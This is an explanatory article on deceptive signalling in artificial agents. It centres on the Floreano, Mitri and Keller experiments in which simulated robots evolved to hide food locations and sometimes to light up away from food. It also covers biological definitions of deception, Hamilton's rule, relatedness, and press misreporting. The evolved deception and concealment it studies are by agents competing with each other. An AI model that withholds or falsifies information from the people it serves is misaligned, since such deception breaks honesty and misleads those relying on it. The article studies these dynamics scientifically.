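# Deceptive signalling in evolved robots, artificial life and multi-agent reinforcement learning

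## What signals and deception mean for artificial agents

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (2009), Mitri, Floreano and Keller bred simulated robots to spend time beside food. Each robot had a blue light that the others could see, and the first generations flashed it at random. In the last ten of 500 generations, 61.5% of the robots never lit up near food, although the robots were not scored on their use of the light.

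Deceptive signalling, broadly defined, is any use of a signal, or of silence, that leads another agent to act on false information. Biologists have long studied it in animals. It also occurs in artificial agents such as robots, simulated creatures and game-playing programs, whose behaviour comes from selection or reward rather than hand-written rules. These agents can be very simple, and the controller of each feeding robot, for example, consisted of 33 numbers. Deciding whether such an agent deceives requires definitions that don't depend on the sender having thoughts or intentions, and most of these come from animal biology.

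### Signals and cues

The biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper (2003) defined a signal as an act or structure that alters the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of that effect, and works because the receiver's response also evolved. Stegmann (2013), in *A primer on information and influence in animal communication*, contrasts signals with cues, which carry information but did not evolve to do so. A rattlesnake's rattle probably evolved to ward off predators, so it is a signal. Warm snakes, which are more agile and dangerous, also rattle with a faster click rate, and California ground squirrels grow more watchful when they hear it. The click rate is a cue because it helps the squirrels but did not evolve to inform them.

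Many artificial agents learn their signals in training instead of inheriting them. Smaldino (2024) points out in *Signaling* that Maynard Smith and Harper's definition can be extended to learned signals, because individual learning and social transmission also preserve some behaviours and discard others. A signal is then a behaviour or message that selection or learning preserved because of its effect on a receiver.

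A behaviour can begin as a cue and become a signal, as the robots' blue light did. A robot that has found food stays there, so even random flashing makes the area around the food brighter than the rest of the arena, and other robots can use the light to find it. Once the rate of flashing can evolve, selection acts on it, because its effect on other robots changes the flasher's own score. Selection made the robots' light less informative, but it can also have the opposite effect. In the simulations of *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication*, when an agent returned to its nest and how long it stayed there began as cues, and selection turned them into reliable signals of where the food was.

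### Withholding, falsifying and functional deception

A robot that turns off its light near food withholds information that other robots could have used. Falsifying means giving misleading information, as a robot would if it lit up near poison in a population whose members approach blue light.

The roboticists Wagner and Arkin (2009) considered two definitions of deception. The first was choosing actions to manipulate beliefs and then taking advantage of the mistaken inferences. They decided against it because it fits poorly with the many passive, unintentional deceptions in biology, and adopted Bond and Robinson's shorter definition, "a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator". Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) start from the same definition when they review deception among learning programs in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*.

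Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, spell the idea out in three conditions:

1. A receiver registers something, Y, from a signaller.
2. The receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaller and that would be appropriate if Y meant X.
3. X is not the case.

For example, Y could be an alarm call and X a predator. Animals usually call when a predator is near, and those that hear the call usually flee, which is all the definition requires for the call to mean "predator". A caller deceives the others if it calls when there is no predator, they flee, and it benefits from their absence. If the caller gains nothing, Searcy and Nowicki class the false alarm as an error. Biologists call deception that benefits the caller in this way functional deception, to distinguish it from intentional deception, in which the signaller means to create a false belief. It is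 disputed whether only the intentional kind should be called deception. Functional deception is behaviour that makes a receiver act as if something false were true, and that persists because this benefits the sender.

The definition is in one respect easier to apply to artificial agents, because the designer of a simulation writes the scoring rule and can log the benefit to each side. A biologist who finds that large frogs have deep croaks can never be certain that the listening females benefit from knowing a male's size, since they might benefit from knowing his age instead.

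Withholding a signal is harder to classify as deception than falsifying one. Searcy and Nowicki describe an animal that calls when it finds more food than it can eat and stays quiet about smaller finds. Its calls are still reliable, and its silence breaks no convention, so they doubt that the silence deceives anyone. The biologist Marc Hauser, whose view they report, counts silence as functional deception when the animal typically calls in that situation and gains by not calling. Hauser's test depends on what receivers had reason to expect, which is a good reason to record withholding and falsifying separately.

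### How selection produces a signal

An evolutionary algorithm is a search procedure modelled on breeding. Mitri and colleagues used one simple enough to follow from start to finish.

Each robot had a genome of 33 genes of 8 bits each, 264 bits in all, with random starting values. Each gene encoded a number between −1 and 1 that set the strength of one connection in the controller, which determined all of the robot's behaviour. The controller's 11 inputs registered the blue and red light in the robot's camera and whether the robot stood on food or poison. Its 3 outputs set the speed of the left track, the speed of the right track, and the blue light. At every time step, the controller calculated the outputs by multiplying the inputs by their connection strengths.

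In each generation, a population of 1,000 robots, divided into 100 groups of ten, went through ten trials of 1,200 time steps each. A robot gained a point for every step near food and lost one for every step near poison. The program ranked all 1,000 robots by their individual scores and kept the best 200 as parents. It paired parents at random, exchanged parts of their genomes with a probability of 0.2 (crossover), and flipped each bit with a probability of 0.01 (mutation), or two to three bits per genome on average. The resulting 1,000 offspring were placed in new random groups for the next generation. Mitri and colleagues ran 20 separate populations for 500 generations each.

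One of the 33 connections runs from the food sensor to the blue light. A mutation that lowers this connection's weight makes a robot dimmer at food. If dimmer robots attract fewer competitors and so feed a little longer, more of them end up among the 200 parents, and the lower weight spreads. The robots do not work this out themselves, and they do not change during their lifetimes.

### How reward produces a signal

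In reinforcement learning the agent does change as it goes. It follows a policy, a rule that turns what it observes into actions or messages, usually by giving each option a probability. Training repeats four steps. The agent receives an observation; it draws an action from its policy; the environment returns a reward, which is a number; and the learning rule adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. One common family of methods makes the adjustment like this:

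change in policy parameters = α × (R − b) × (direction that makes the chosen action more likely)

Here α is a small step size, R is the reward that followed the action, and b is the average reward the agent has been getting. Suppose an agent beside food flashes half the time. It collects 6 points on average when it flashes, because rivals arrive, and 10 when it stays dark, so b is 8. R − b is typically −2 after a flash and +2 after staying dark, so flashing becomes less likely and staying dark more likely. After thousands of these updates, the agent hardly flashes at all. The result resembles what selection did to the robots, because in both cases staying dark raised the score.

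Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents at once, so each agent faces others that are changing their own policies, unlike a maze, which stays the same while an agent learns to run it. Li and colleagues list this "non-stationarity" among the inherent difficulties of learning in games, along with non-transitivity, the rock-paper-scissors pattern in which a new policy beats the last one but loses to an older one. Evolving populations present the same difficulties. Because receivers adapt, a message has no fixed value, and a false message that earned 10 points early in training may earn nothing later. When a false signal appears partway through a run, the most one can conclude is that it benefited the sender against the receivers at that time.

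### Conflict of interest and relatedness

A signaller and a receiver have a conflict of interest when they would prefer different responses from the receiver. Noble (1999), in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, expresses this in terms of how a successful communication affects the signaller's fitness, P<sub>S</sub>, and the receiver's, P<sub>R</sub>. Their interests conflict when one effect is positive and the other negative. If both are positive, they have a common interest in communicating. If both are negative, neither has any reason to take part, so there is no conflict.

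An animal or robot that finds a small supply of food might be able to call another to it. If the caller would lose 2 points of food by sharing and the hearer would gain 6, then P<sub>S</sub> = −2 and P<sub>R</sub> = +6. The caller would do better to keep quiet, even though calling would leave the pair 4 points better off in total.

Relatedness can reverse this. It measures the degree to which two agents share genes, and so how much one agent's success counts in the evolution of the other's behaviour. The biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, as Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, state it, is that a helpful behaviour spreads when

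rb − c > 0

where c is the cost to the helper, b the benefit to the one helped, and r their relatedness. With the food call, c = 2 and b = 6:

| Relatedness r | 6r − 2 | Does calling spread? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (strangers) | −2 | No |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | No |
| 0.5 | +1 | Yes |
| 1 (clones) | +4 | Yes |

The same arithmetic applies to lying. Suppose a false call sends the hearer to an empty corner, leaving the caller 2 points better off and the hearer 4 points worse off. The lie is then worth 2 − 4r points to the caller's genes, which is a gain of 2 among strangers (r = 0), nothing at r = 0.5, and a loss of 2 among clones (r = 1).

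In robot experiments, the experimenter sets relatedness (r). *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports simulations in which each of 100 robots worked either with a random member of the population (r = 0) or with a clone of itself (r = 1). Over 500 generations, the clones evolved to help each other at high rates. The robots with unrelated partners evolved to help less often than they would have by accident, which means they avoided helping. Waibel and colleagues found the same pattern in robots that pushed tokens for points. According to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, unrelated robots took the small tokens that each could push for its own gain, while related robots pushed the large ones together, to their individual disadvantage.

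The robots that stopped lighting up near food were strangers in this sense, because the program assigned offspring to groups at random. They also competed for food, since at most eight of the ten robots in a group could feed at the same time.

### Why receivers listen

Up to the 1970s, many students of animal behaviour treated communication as a cooperative exchange of information. In 1978, Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued instead that natural selection favours signallers that manipulate receivers for their own advantage, and that any information that does pass between them is likely to be false. Searcy and Nowicki find a puzzle here, because selection also acts on receivers. If signals are often false, receivers should evolve to ignore them, and senders would then gain nothing from false signals. That makes it hard to explain why signals exist at all.

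In the food call example, a hearer gains 6 points by answering a true call and loses 4 by answering a false one. If a share p of calls is true, answering is worth 6p − 4(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when p is more than 0.4. Biologists call a signal "honest on average" when receivers do better by attending to it than by ignoring it. Lies can persist while p stays above 0.4, but if they become so common that p falls below it, hearers do better to ignore the calls and false calls stop working.

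Among unrelated agents, a caller loses 2 points by making an honest food call, so selection removes honest callers while rewarding liars, and p should drop toward zero. Deception can last only if something else keeps supplying honest signals. Sometimes another species supplies them. The harmless scarlet kingsnake has stripes much like those of the venomous coral snake, and Smaldino notes that the disguise works as long as coral snakes are common enough for predators to be right to stay away. In other cases, the sender's body limits how much it can deceive. When Pisanski and Reby (2021), in *Efficacy in deceptive vocal exaggeration of human body size*, asked men to make their voices sound bigger, listeners overestimated their height by 3.4 cm on average. But the listeners' guesses still tracked differences between the men about as well as they did with honest voices, because vocal anatomy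 constrains how far a voice can shift.

In the robot arena, accurate signals were a by-product of feeding, because a robot had to stay at the food to score and any light it gave off there revealed the food's location.

Searcy and Nowicki (2019), in *Signal reliability and intraspecific deception*, expect signals to be reliable on average at evolutionary equilibrium, when neither signallers nor receivers can do better by changing. Artificial agents may not have reached equilibrium when an experimenter stops a run after a set number of generations or training steps. If a false signal still works at that point, receivers may just not have had time to stop responding to it.

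## Evolved robots that drew rivals away from food

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, studied when robots that share a food source would evolve to signal its position. They bred robots under four combinations of relatedness and selection. Three of these produced signals that raised the robots' scores. In the fourth, unrelated robots competed as individuals. They lit up away from the food, other robots approached the light, and the population scored worse than robots that had no lights. Floreano and colleagues called this signalling deceptive. The same research group's experiment in which most robots went dark near food came two years later and used nearly the same robots. It gives some reason to doubt that "deceptive" is the right word for the earlier result.

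### The arena and the robots

The arena was a square, 3 m on each side, with a food source near one corner and a poison source near the opposite one. Both were red lights that a robot could see from anywhere in the arena. They differed only in the disc of paper underneath, 25 cm in radius, which was gray at the food and black at the poison. The sensors on a robot's underside could register the colour only after it drove onto the paper, so information from other robots about which light was the food could save it a wasted trip.

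Ten robots started each trial at random positions. As in the 2009 experiment, a colony went through ten one-minute trials, each made up of 1,200 cycles of 50 milliseconds, and robots gained points at the food and lost them at the poison. Again, only eight robots could fit at the food, and they sometimes pushed each other away from it. Robots lost no points for turning on their blue light, a ring around the body, but a robot that lit up while feeding might lose its place to the robots it attracted.

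The controller worked like the 2009 one but lacked a constant eleventh input, so its 10 inputs and 3 outputs needed 30 weights instead of 33, stored in a 240-bit genome. Eight of the inputs gave the amounts of red and blue in each quarter of the view from a 360° camera. The robots' only memory came from the other two inputs, for food and poison, which jumped to 1 on contact and then faded by 5% per cycle, halving in about 0.7 seconds. The blue light came on whenever its output, which ranged from −1 to 1, was above zero.

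A robot needs only a few weights to light up everywhere except at food. Positive weights from the red inputs would keep the light on wherever the robot can see a source, and a large negative weight from the food input would switch it off at the food. Steering toward blue light depends on different weights, from the blue inputs to the tracks. A robot's signalling and its response to signals could therefore evolve separately.

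### Four treatments

Each run began with 1,000 random genomes in 100 colonies and lasted 500 generations. Floreano and colleagues varied two things between runs. Each colony had either ten clones or ten unrelated robots, and the 200 parents of the next generation were either the best 200 individuals in the population or all the members of the best 20 colonies. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times with working lights and, as a control, 20 times with the lights disabled.

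The four treatments were not equally good at breeding foragers even when the robots had no lights, so each treatment is best compared with its own control. The science writer Zimmer (2007), in *Evolving Robotspeak*, gives approximate scores for the robots without lights, which the table below uses. Unrelated robots chosen by colony did worst. Floreano and colleagues attribute the differences to the efficiency of selection. A good colony of ten different robots could carry some poor ones into the next generation. Mitri (2009), in *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, a doctoral thesis that retells the experiment, reports that the light raised average scores by between 7% and 17% in three treatments and lowered them by 4.7% in the other.

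| Colony members | Parents chosen by | Approximate score without light | Signals that evolved | Effect of the light on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Colony score | 200 | At food (12 runs) or at poison (8 runs) | +14% |
| Clones | Individual score | 170 | At food or at poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Colony score | 120 | At food or at poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Individual score | 160 | Away from food | −4.7% |

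Hamilton's rule predicts the good results among clones. Colony-level selection has a similar effect on unrelated robots, because every robot in a chosen colony becomes a parent whatever its own score, so it gains nothing by outscoring its neighbours.

### Two codes that helped

Floreano and colleagues described a population's signals as the share of time robots were lit at the food minus the share of time they were lit at the poison. To measure the response to these signals, they put a robot 50 cm from a stationary, lit robot and checked half a second later whether it had moved closer or further away.

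Two opposite codes evolved among clones chosen by colony score. In 12 of the 20 runs the robots lit up mainly near food, and in all 12 they approached blue light. In the other 8 they lit up mainly near poison, and in 7 of these they moved away from blue light. Signalling food worked better, with an average score of 259.6 against 197.0 for signalling poison. A robot at the food can keep signalling while it feeds, and its blue light stays visible when the crowd of feeding robots blocks the food's red light. A robot has to be at the poison to signal it, and it loses points there. Similar robots without lights scored about 200, so the poison code seems to have brought little or no gain.

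Even so, none of these populations changed codes in the last 200 generations. Switching to the better code requires two changes, and either one alone lowers the score. If robots that avoid blue light begin to light up at food, they repel their own colony from it. If they begin to approach blue light while their colony still marks poison, they drive to the poison.

The other two helpful treatments support this. In populations that signalled poison, robots lit up on only 18.3% of the cycles they spent at it when clones were chosen individually and 24.0% when unrelated robots were chosen by colony, compared with 82.3% when clones were chosen by colony. Robots lose less by abandoning such a weak signal, and four populations did switch from signalling poison to signalling food, three of them made up of clones.

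### Light in the wrong place

Unrelated robots selected on their individual scores gained nothing, through shared genes or a colony score, from helping their neighbours. In all 20 runs they tended to light up far from the food. In 17 of those runs, other robots on average approached the light, although Floreano and colleagues had expected them to avoid it or at least ignore it. If approach and avoidance had been equally likely, a result that lopsided would occur about once in 800 experiments.

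In their explanation, the attraction to blue light evolved first. In the early generations the robots flashed at random, but their light was a cue to the food because they gathered there. Robots that steered toward blue light tended to reach the food sooner and leave more offspring, although no robot was yet signalling anything. Once most of the population steered toward blue light, a robot that lit up elsewhere could draw rivals away from the food and reduce the competition there.

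Animals exploit existing responses in much the same way. Mitri gives the example of a parent bird that fakes an injury, which can lead a predator away from its young because predators attack injured birds as easy prey. *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication* (2024) describes spiders that lure male moths by imitating the scent of female moths. The males' attraction to the scent evolved because it leads them to mates, and it persists despite the spiders because it still does so often enough.

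Two results supported Floreano and colleagues' account. First, in an additional experiment, they forced the robots to flash at random throughout, and the robots still evolved to approach blue light. Mitri and colleagues later published a full version of this test, in which the attraction became statistically significant after nine generations. Crowding at the food is therefore enough to produce the attraction, even without honest signallers. Second, the attraction weakened over the last 200 generations of the main experiment, as one would expect if following the light had become less useful.

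This supports the first half of the story better than the second, because attraction would also weaken if the robots went dark at the food and their lights elsewhere did nothing. It is also unclear how a robot benefits from lighting up away from food. It is not feeding at that moment, so it gains only if it reaches the food later and finds a place that a rival would otherwise have taken. Any other robot feeding there benefits just as much from the rival's absence, and the robots that the light attracts are now close to the signaller and may go on to the food with it.

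### Falsifying or withholding

The robots were signalling falsely if their lights drew rivals to places without food and evolved because this kept the rivals away from the food. If the robots had only evolved to go dark while feeding, and their lights elsewhere were left over from the random flashing of the first generations, they were withholding information.

The strongest evidence for falsifying is that robots with lights scored 4.7% lower than robots without them. If the robots had kept their lights off at the food, and their lights elsewhere had affected no one, the two groups should have scored the same, so the light must have harmed some of the robots.

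Mitri used the 2009 version of the experiment to examine which robots lowered the average score. Nearly all the robots, 97.7%, responded to blue light only mildly or moderately, and their scores did not differ significantly from the best. The other 2.3% approached or avoided it strongly and scored 0.01 on average, compared with 0.29 for the best group. Mitri attributes the lower average to this minority, which mutation keeps producing. By these figures, though, the minority would reduce the average by only about 2%, so it may not account for the whole loss. Some of the minority followed blue light wherever it appeared, and a false signal would hurt those robots most.

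In the 2009 experiment, the robots started out lit about half the time everywhere. Mitri and colleagues found that they then evolved to light up less, with a much larger fall near the food than elsewhere. If lighting up away from food had worked as a lure, selection should have kept it common or made it more common. The decline looks more like robots hiding the food than luring rivals away from it.

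Individual lights can also mislead while the light as a whole remains useful. Suppose eight robots are feeding, each lit 10% of the time, and two are wandering elsewhere, each lit half the time. On average 0.8 lights are on at the food and 1 elsewhere, so any given light is more likely to be away from the food than at it. But the paper disc at the food covers only about 2% of the arena, and the other light is spread over the remaining 98%, so a robot that heads for blue light will still find the food more often than one that drives at random. This would explain why the robots never stopped approaching the light, though it would also mean that some of them went to the wrong place because of it.

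Searcy and Nowicki set three conditions for deception, and the robots' behaviour fits them in part. A robot registers a blue light and approaches it, which would be appropriate if the light meant food, and there is no food. The conditions also require that the robot that lit up benefits, and nobody has measured whether it does. A run in which the lights worked only at the food would show whether robots lose anything when they can no longer light up elsewhere. Floreano and colleagues ran controls with the lights off everywhere and with random flashing, but neither isolates the effect of lights away from food. There is good evidence that the robots withheld information, and it remains possible that they also falsified it.

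Mitri's own wording moved in this direction. The thesis repeats much of the 2007 text almost word for word, but replaces "deceptive signaling" with "communication that decreases performance of receivers". It concludes that the robots concealed information and did not evolve to deceive each other. Part of the disagreement is about the baseline for judging a signal's effect on receivers. In the thesis, a signal is deceptive only if it evolved because it leaves receivers worse off than if they had received nothing. It is unreliable if it leaves them worse off than an unselected cue would, such as random flashing. The robots' light was clearly less informative than random flashing, so it was unreliable by this standard. Under Hauser's broader test, the silence at the food might still count as deception, because the robots had evolved to approach light where there was food.

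Later papers describe this research in different ways. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026), which reports experiments with another type of small robot, summarises the work on conflicting interests as the suppression of information. *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication* cites the 2007 experiment as an example of deceptive communication.

### What ran on physical robots

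All the evolution took place in a computer simulation that modelled the physics of a real robot, the s-bot, because using physical robots would have been too slow. At one minute per trial, a single run of 500 generations would have taken ten physical robots 347 days of non-stop running, and the experiment had 160 runs, including the controls.

Floreano and colleagues also loaded an evolved genome into real s-bots and found that they behaved like the simulated ones. This is good evidence that the simulated driving, seeing and signalling were realistic. However, the paper gives no scores for the physical robots and does not identify the treatment their genome came from. All the figures for the robots that lit up away from food come from simulation.

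### "Lying robots" in the press

Zimmer's article is the most faithful of the popular accounts. It explains that the robots began with random wiring and evolved in simulation, and it describes all four treatments. But it also says that robots followed the false light even when this meant abandoning their food, which Floreano and colleagues did not report. They tested the response to light by placing a robot near a lit one, and did not check whether feeding robots left their food.

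Other accounts misreport the experiment. MIT Technology Review's *Robots Evolve to Deceive* (2007) says that families of robots flashed far from the food to draw away outsiders introduced by the researchers. That would be a reasonable prediction from Hamilton's rule, but the experiment did not test it. Every colony had either ten clones or ten unrelated robots, and the unrelated ones produced the light away from food. *Robots provide clues to evolution of communication*, a summary from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, reports deceptive signals in only some of the colonies of unrelated, individually selected robots, whereas the paper reports the tendency in all 20 runs.

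The most dramatic version is Abrams's *80. Robots Evolve And Learn How to Lie*, in the magazine Discover, which describes "cheater" robots that told others the poison was food and then went off to feed, and heroes that signalled danger and died to save the rest. Gizmodo's *Scientists Invent Robots That Lie, Real Bender Closer Than Ever* repeated the story and had the victims rolling to their "battery-death". Both characters have some basis in the experiment. The unrelated robots did light up more at poison than at food, and clones in some runs did mark the poison to their own disadvantage. But poison only subtracted points, and no robot died of it. The idea of heroism came at least partly from Floreano, whom Abrams quotes comparing the robots to an animal that cries out at a predator and gets eaten while the others escape.

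Press coverage in 2009 was about the later experiment, though its headlines were much the same. Yong (2009), in *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, accurately describes how the robots came to conceal the food. Popular Science (2009) wrote that they "learned to lie", and that the robots which evolved an aversion to blue light were looking for the liars. The first genomes were random, but Popular Science also wrote that the researchers had programmed the first generation to light up at food, which makes it look like a betrayal when later generations went dark.

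## How evolved robots came to hide food, and when they signalled reliably

The unrelated robots in the 2007 experiment kept approaching blue light, even though they tended to light up far from the food. Mitri and colleagues designed their 2009 experiment to explain this. They bred two sets of 20 populations of unrelated robots, selected on their individual scores. In one set, each robot's light came on at random, with a probability of 0.5 at each time step, so selection could change only how the robots moved. In the other set, the genome also controlled the light, so comparing the two sets shows how selection changed the robots' use of it.

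### Measuring how much a light reveals

The comparison required a measure of how much a robot could learn about the food's position from the blue light it saw. Mitri and colleagues based theirs on entropy, the measure of uncertainty in Claude Shannon's information theory. They calculated it from the robot's own camera images:

1. At each time step before the robot reaches the food, rank the four quadrants of its view by the amount of blue light in them, brightest first.
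2. Note the rank of the quadrant that contains the food.
3. Over all the steps, work out the share in which the food was in the brightest quadrant (w<sub>1</sub>), the second brightest (w<sub>2</sub>), the third (w<sub>3</sub>) and the dimmest (w<sub>4</sub>).

The entropy of these shares is

H = −(w<sub>1</sub> ln w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> ln w<sub>2</sub> + w<sub>3</sub> ln w<sub>3</sub> + w<sub>4</sub> ln w<sub>4</sub>)

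It is zero if the food is always in the quadrant of the same rank. It reaches its maximum, H<sub>max</sub> = ln 4, or about 1.39, if the food is equally likely to be in any of them. The index turns this into a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (perfect information):

R = (H<sub>max</sub> − H) / H<sub>max</sub>

Small values of the index R can matter a good deal to a robot looking for food. Suppose the shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The four terms of H are then 0.367, 0.361, 0.322 and 0.230, which add up to 1.280, so R is (1.386 − 1.280) / 1.386, or about 0.08. A robot that always drove toward the brightest quadrant would still be heading for the food 40% of the time, compared with 25% if it chose at random.

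The order of the shares doesn't affect R. If the blue light were always opposite the food, so that the food was always in the dimmest quadrant, R would be 1, because the index measures how informative the light is, not whether it is truthful. Robots could evolve to drive away from blue light and find the food as easily as they would with an honest signal. A light that consistently pointed the wrong way would therefore be a poor way to mislead rivals for long. They could not evolve to find food using a light unrelated to its direction.

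The 2009 experiment used a version of the index called I, which covers every step until the robot reaches the food, including steps on which it sees no blue light. A 2011 experiment by the same researchers used R, which leaves out the steps without visible blue light. If the robots in a population stopped emitting light except for a rare flash at the food, the value of I would be close to zero because robots would seldom see anything useful, but R would be high because the few lights they did see would be at the food.

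### How the information rose and fell

In the populations with random light, blue light was more concentrated near the food than elsewhere in the arena from the third generation on. To measure how robots responded to blue light, Mitri and colleagues placed each one 35 cm along both axes from a stationary lit robot. After ten time steps, they recorded whether the tested robot had moved closer or further away. The score was the number of approaches minus retreats, divided by the number of tests. It averaged 0.2 from generation 9 onward and kept rising.

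The populations that controlled their own light began in much the same way and then changed course:

| Generation | Populations whose light could evolve |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Robots are lit about half the time everywhere |
| 16 | Information peaks at I = 0.12 |
| 22 | Information is now lower than in the random-light populations, and stays lower |
| 36 | Attraction to blue light stops rising and begins to fall |
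| 46 | The steep fall in information ends |
| 52 | From here on, robots light up less near the food than near the poison |
| 50–100 | Information settles at a low level and stays there |
| 200 | Attraction has stopped falling, but remains above zero |

The index would be 0.12 if the food were in the brightest quadrant half the time and in the other three 20%, 20% and 10% of the time. At that level, a robot that emitted light near the food was likely to attract rivals, and selection began to favour dimmer robots.

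The information in the light began to fall after generation 16, but the receivers' attraction to it rose for another 20 generations, since the light could still be worth following. Attraction then declined, averaging 0.06 from generation 36 to the end, less than a third of its average in the random-light populations. It never reached zero, because the light never became completely uninformative. This explains the result that had surprised the researchers in 2007.

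### Why the robots never went completely dark

Some cues are impossible to hide. Mitri and colleagues give the example of a small rodent, which can choose quieter ground but cannot cross a forest floor in silence. The robots could have hidden their cue, because a strong negative connection from the food sensor to the light would have kept the light off at the food. Yet the average robot in the last ten generations still had its light on for 13% of its time there.

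This happens because selection against lighting up at the food weakens as fewer robots do it. When the light is informative, robots are strongly attracted to it, and a robot that lights up at the food loses feeding time. Once most robots stay dark there, the light carries less information and robots are less attracted to it. A robot that still lights up then draws few rivals and loses little feeding time, while mutation keeps producing robots that light up.

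In a textbook model of this balance, mutation turns a fraction u of dark robots into bright ones each generation, and bright robots leave a fraction s fewer offspring. The share of bright robots settles at u/s. If u is 0.01, that share is 10% when s is 0.1, but 50% when s is 0.02. In the robot experiments, s shrank as the population went dark, so light emission stopped declining well before it disappeared. Game models also produce stable mixtures of honest and dishonest signals, but those can persist without mutation.

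Mitri and colleagues tested this account in two ways. First, they estimated how strongly selection acted against emitting light near the food in each generation, and checked whether it was stronger when the robots were more attracted to light. It was, but the average correlation was only 0.13, and the correlation was statistically significant in 11 of the 20 populations. This modestly supports the central step in the argument, though single-generation estimates of selection are bound to be noisy.

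The second test lowered the mutation rate a hundredfold, along with the crossover rate, from generation 250 onward. (The paper and Mitri's thesis give different absolute mutation rates but the same size of cut.) Lowering the rates from the start would have left the robots too little variation to evolve good foraging. By generation 500, the robots had their lights on for 8% of their time at the food, compared with 12% at the normal rates.

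A reduction of one third is small compared with the textbook model's prediction that cutting u to a hundredth would also cut the share of bright robots to a hundredth if s stayed the same. But the reported standard deviation rose from 0.10 to 0.24. With an average of only 0.08, a spread that wide means that most populations were almost entirely dark at the food, while one or two were lit there most of the time. The low mutation rate therefore probably had the predicted effect in most populations. The exceptions may have lacked the mutations they needed to turn their lights off.

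The amount of information and the attraction to blue light did not change detectably. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to better foraging. With fewer harmful mutations, more robots gathered at the food. No robot could control how many others were next to it, and their combined light could be as informative as before even though each flashed less often.

The balance left the robots very unlike one another. Mitri and colleagues examined 200,000 of them, the members of all 20 populations over the last ten generations:

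| Behaviour | Share of robots |
|---|---|
| Never lit up near food | 61.5% |
| Lit up more than half the time near food | 11.2% |
| Were repelled by blue light | 32.6% |
| Were attracted to it more than twice as strongly as average | 36.1% |

Some of this variety comes from new mutations, and the count includes robots that selection was about to remove. But the random-light populations mutated at the same rate, and their members varied slightly less in their response to light (a standard deviation of 0.13, compared with 0.15). We would expect this if selection on the response was weaker where the light was less informative. Mitri and colleagues suggest that a similar balance could explain why animals with conflicting interests often vary so much in their signals, as moths do in their camouflage.

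### Relatedness and reliable light

The 2007 experiment had compared only clones and unrelated robots. In 2011, Mitri, Floreano and Keller tested five levels of relatedness, including intermediate ones, in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*. At each level, 30 populations evolved for 500 generations, with selection based on individual scores. Each population had 100 groups of eight robots, and only six robots could fit around the food.

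They defined relatedness as the probability that the robot receiving a signal is a clone of the robot sending it. A group of eight contains 28 pairs, so they could set this probability by mixing clones in different proportions:

| Sets of clones in a group | Pairs of clones | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|
| Eight different robots | 0 of 28 | 0 |
| 3, 3 and 2 | 7 of 28 | 0.25 |
| 6, and two single robots | 15 of 28 | 0.54 |
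| 7, and one single robot | 21 of 28 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 28 of 28 | 1 |

The robots could not tell clones from strangers, so a robot in a mixed group could not favour its kin by signalling only to them.

Relatedness made signals more reliable, and populations with more reliable signals foraged better. As relatedness rose, robots lit up more near the food and less near the poison and elsewhere. Across the populations, the correlation between relatedness and the reliability index R was 0.58, and the correlation between R and the robots' scores was 0.84. Relatedness therefore accounted for about a third of the variation in reliability, so equally related populations could still evolve quite different signals.

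Clones might also have scored better for reasons unrelated to light. To rule this out, Mitri and colleagues bred further populations that could not see blue light. The way these robots used their lights could still evolve, but the lights had no effect on other robots. In these populations, relatedness made no significant difference to the score.

Each step in relatedness from 0 to 0.75 raised the score, while 0.75 and 1 gave about the same result. The rise may have been gradual because what a robot lost by signalling varied from moment to moment. A robot feeding alone loses nothing by attracting a second, while one that attracts a seventh may lose its place. If signalling always took the same amount of fitness, c, from the signaller and gave the same benefit, b, to others, Hamilton's rule would predict a sudden switch from hiding to signalling once relatedness passed c/b.

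The unrelated robots again produced the least reliable light. Their R was lower than that of unrelated robots that could not see blue, whose signalling had no consequences. R excludes the steps on which no light is visible, so silence alone does not explain the loss of information. The lights that did appear were also a poorer guide to the food.

They also scored lower than the blind robots, which is harder to explain. Mitri and colleagues note that the blind robots' light inadvertently revealed some information about the food, and that selection removed this information when robots could see the light. That explains the difference in reliability but not the difference in scores, because blind robots could not use the information. Seeing blue light must have harmed the unrelated robots somehow, either through false lights or because a minority of robots over-responded to the light, which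 was Mitri's explanation for the similar loss in the earlier experiments.

### Counting signals does not measure honesty

Biologists can seldom measure what an animal sees or hears, so they often judge how honest it is by how frequently it signals. Mitri and colleagues cite barn swallow chicks, which beg less intensely when their nestmates are siblings, and ground squirrels, which give more alarm calls when their neighbours are kin. Biologists interpret both the decrease and the increase as signs of honesty among relatives, because a begging chick takes food from its nestmates while a calling squirrel helps its neighbours.

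The total amount of light the robots emitted had no significant correlation with relatedness (0.1). Related robots lit up more at the food but less everywhere else, and the two changes largely cancelled out. How often robots lit up also did not reliably predict how well a population did, since the populations that lit up most had the highest scores among clones but the lowest among unrelated robots.

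The robots lost no points for emitting light in these runs, which may have allowed useless flashing to persist. Mitri and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment, deducting 0.04 points for every step a robot was lit. A robot that never turned its light off would lose 48 points in a trial, 4% of the maximum score. The table gives the correlations with the score within each level of relatedness, with the deducted points added back so that the score reflects only how well the robots foraged.

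| Relatedness | Frequency, free light | Reliability, free light | Frequency, costly light | Reliability, costly light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.49 | Not significant | −0.37 | Above 0.41 |
| 0.25 | Not significant | Above 0.6 | −0.45 | Not significant |
| 0.54 | Not significant | Above 0.6 | Above 0.69 | Above 0.41 |
| 0.75 | Not significant | Above 0.6 | Above 0.69 | Above 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.88 | Above 0.6 | Above 0.69 | Above 0.41 |

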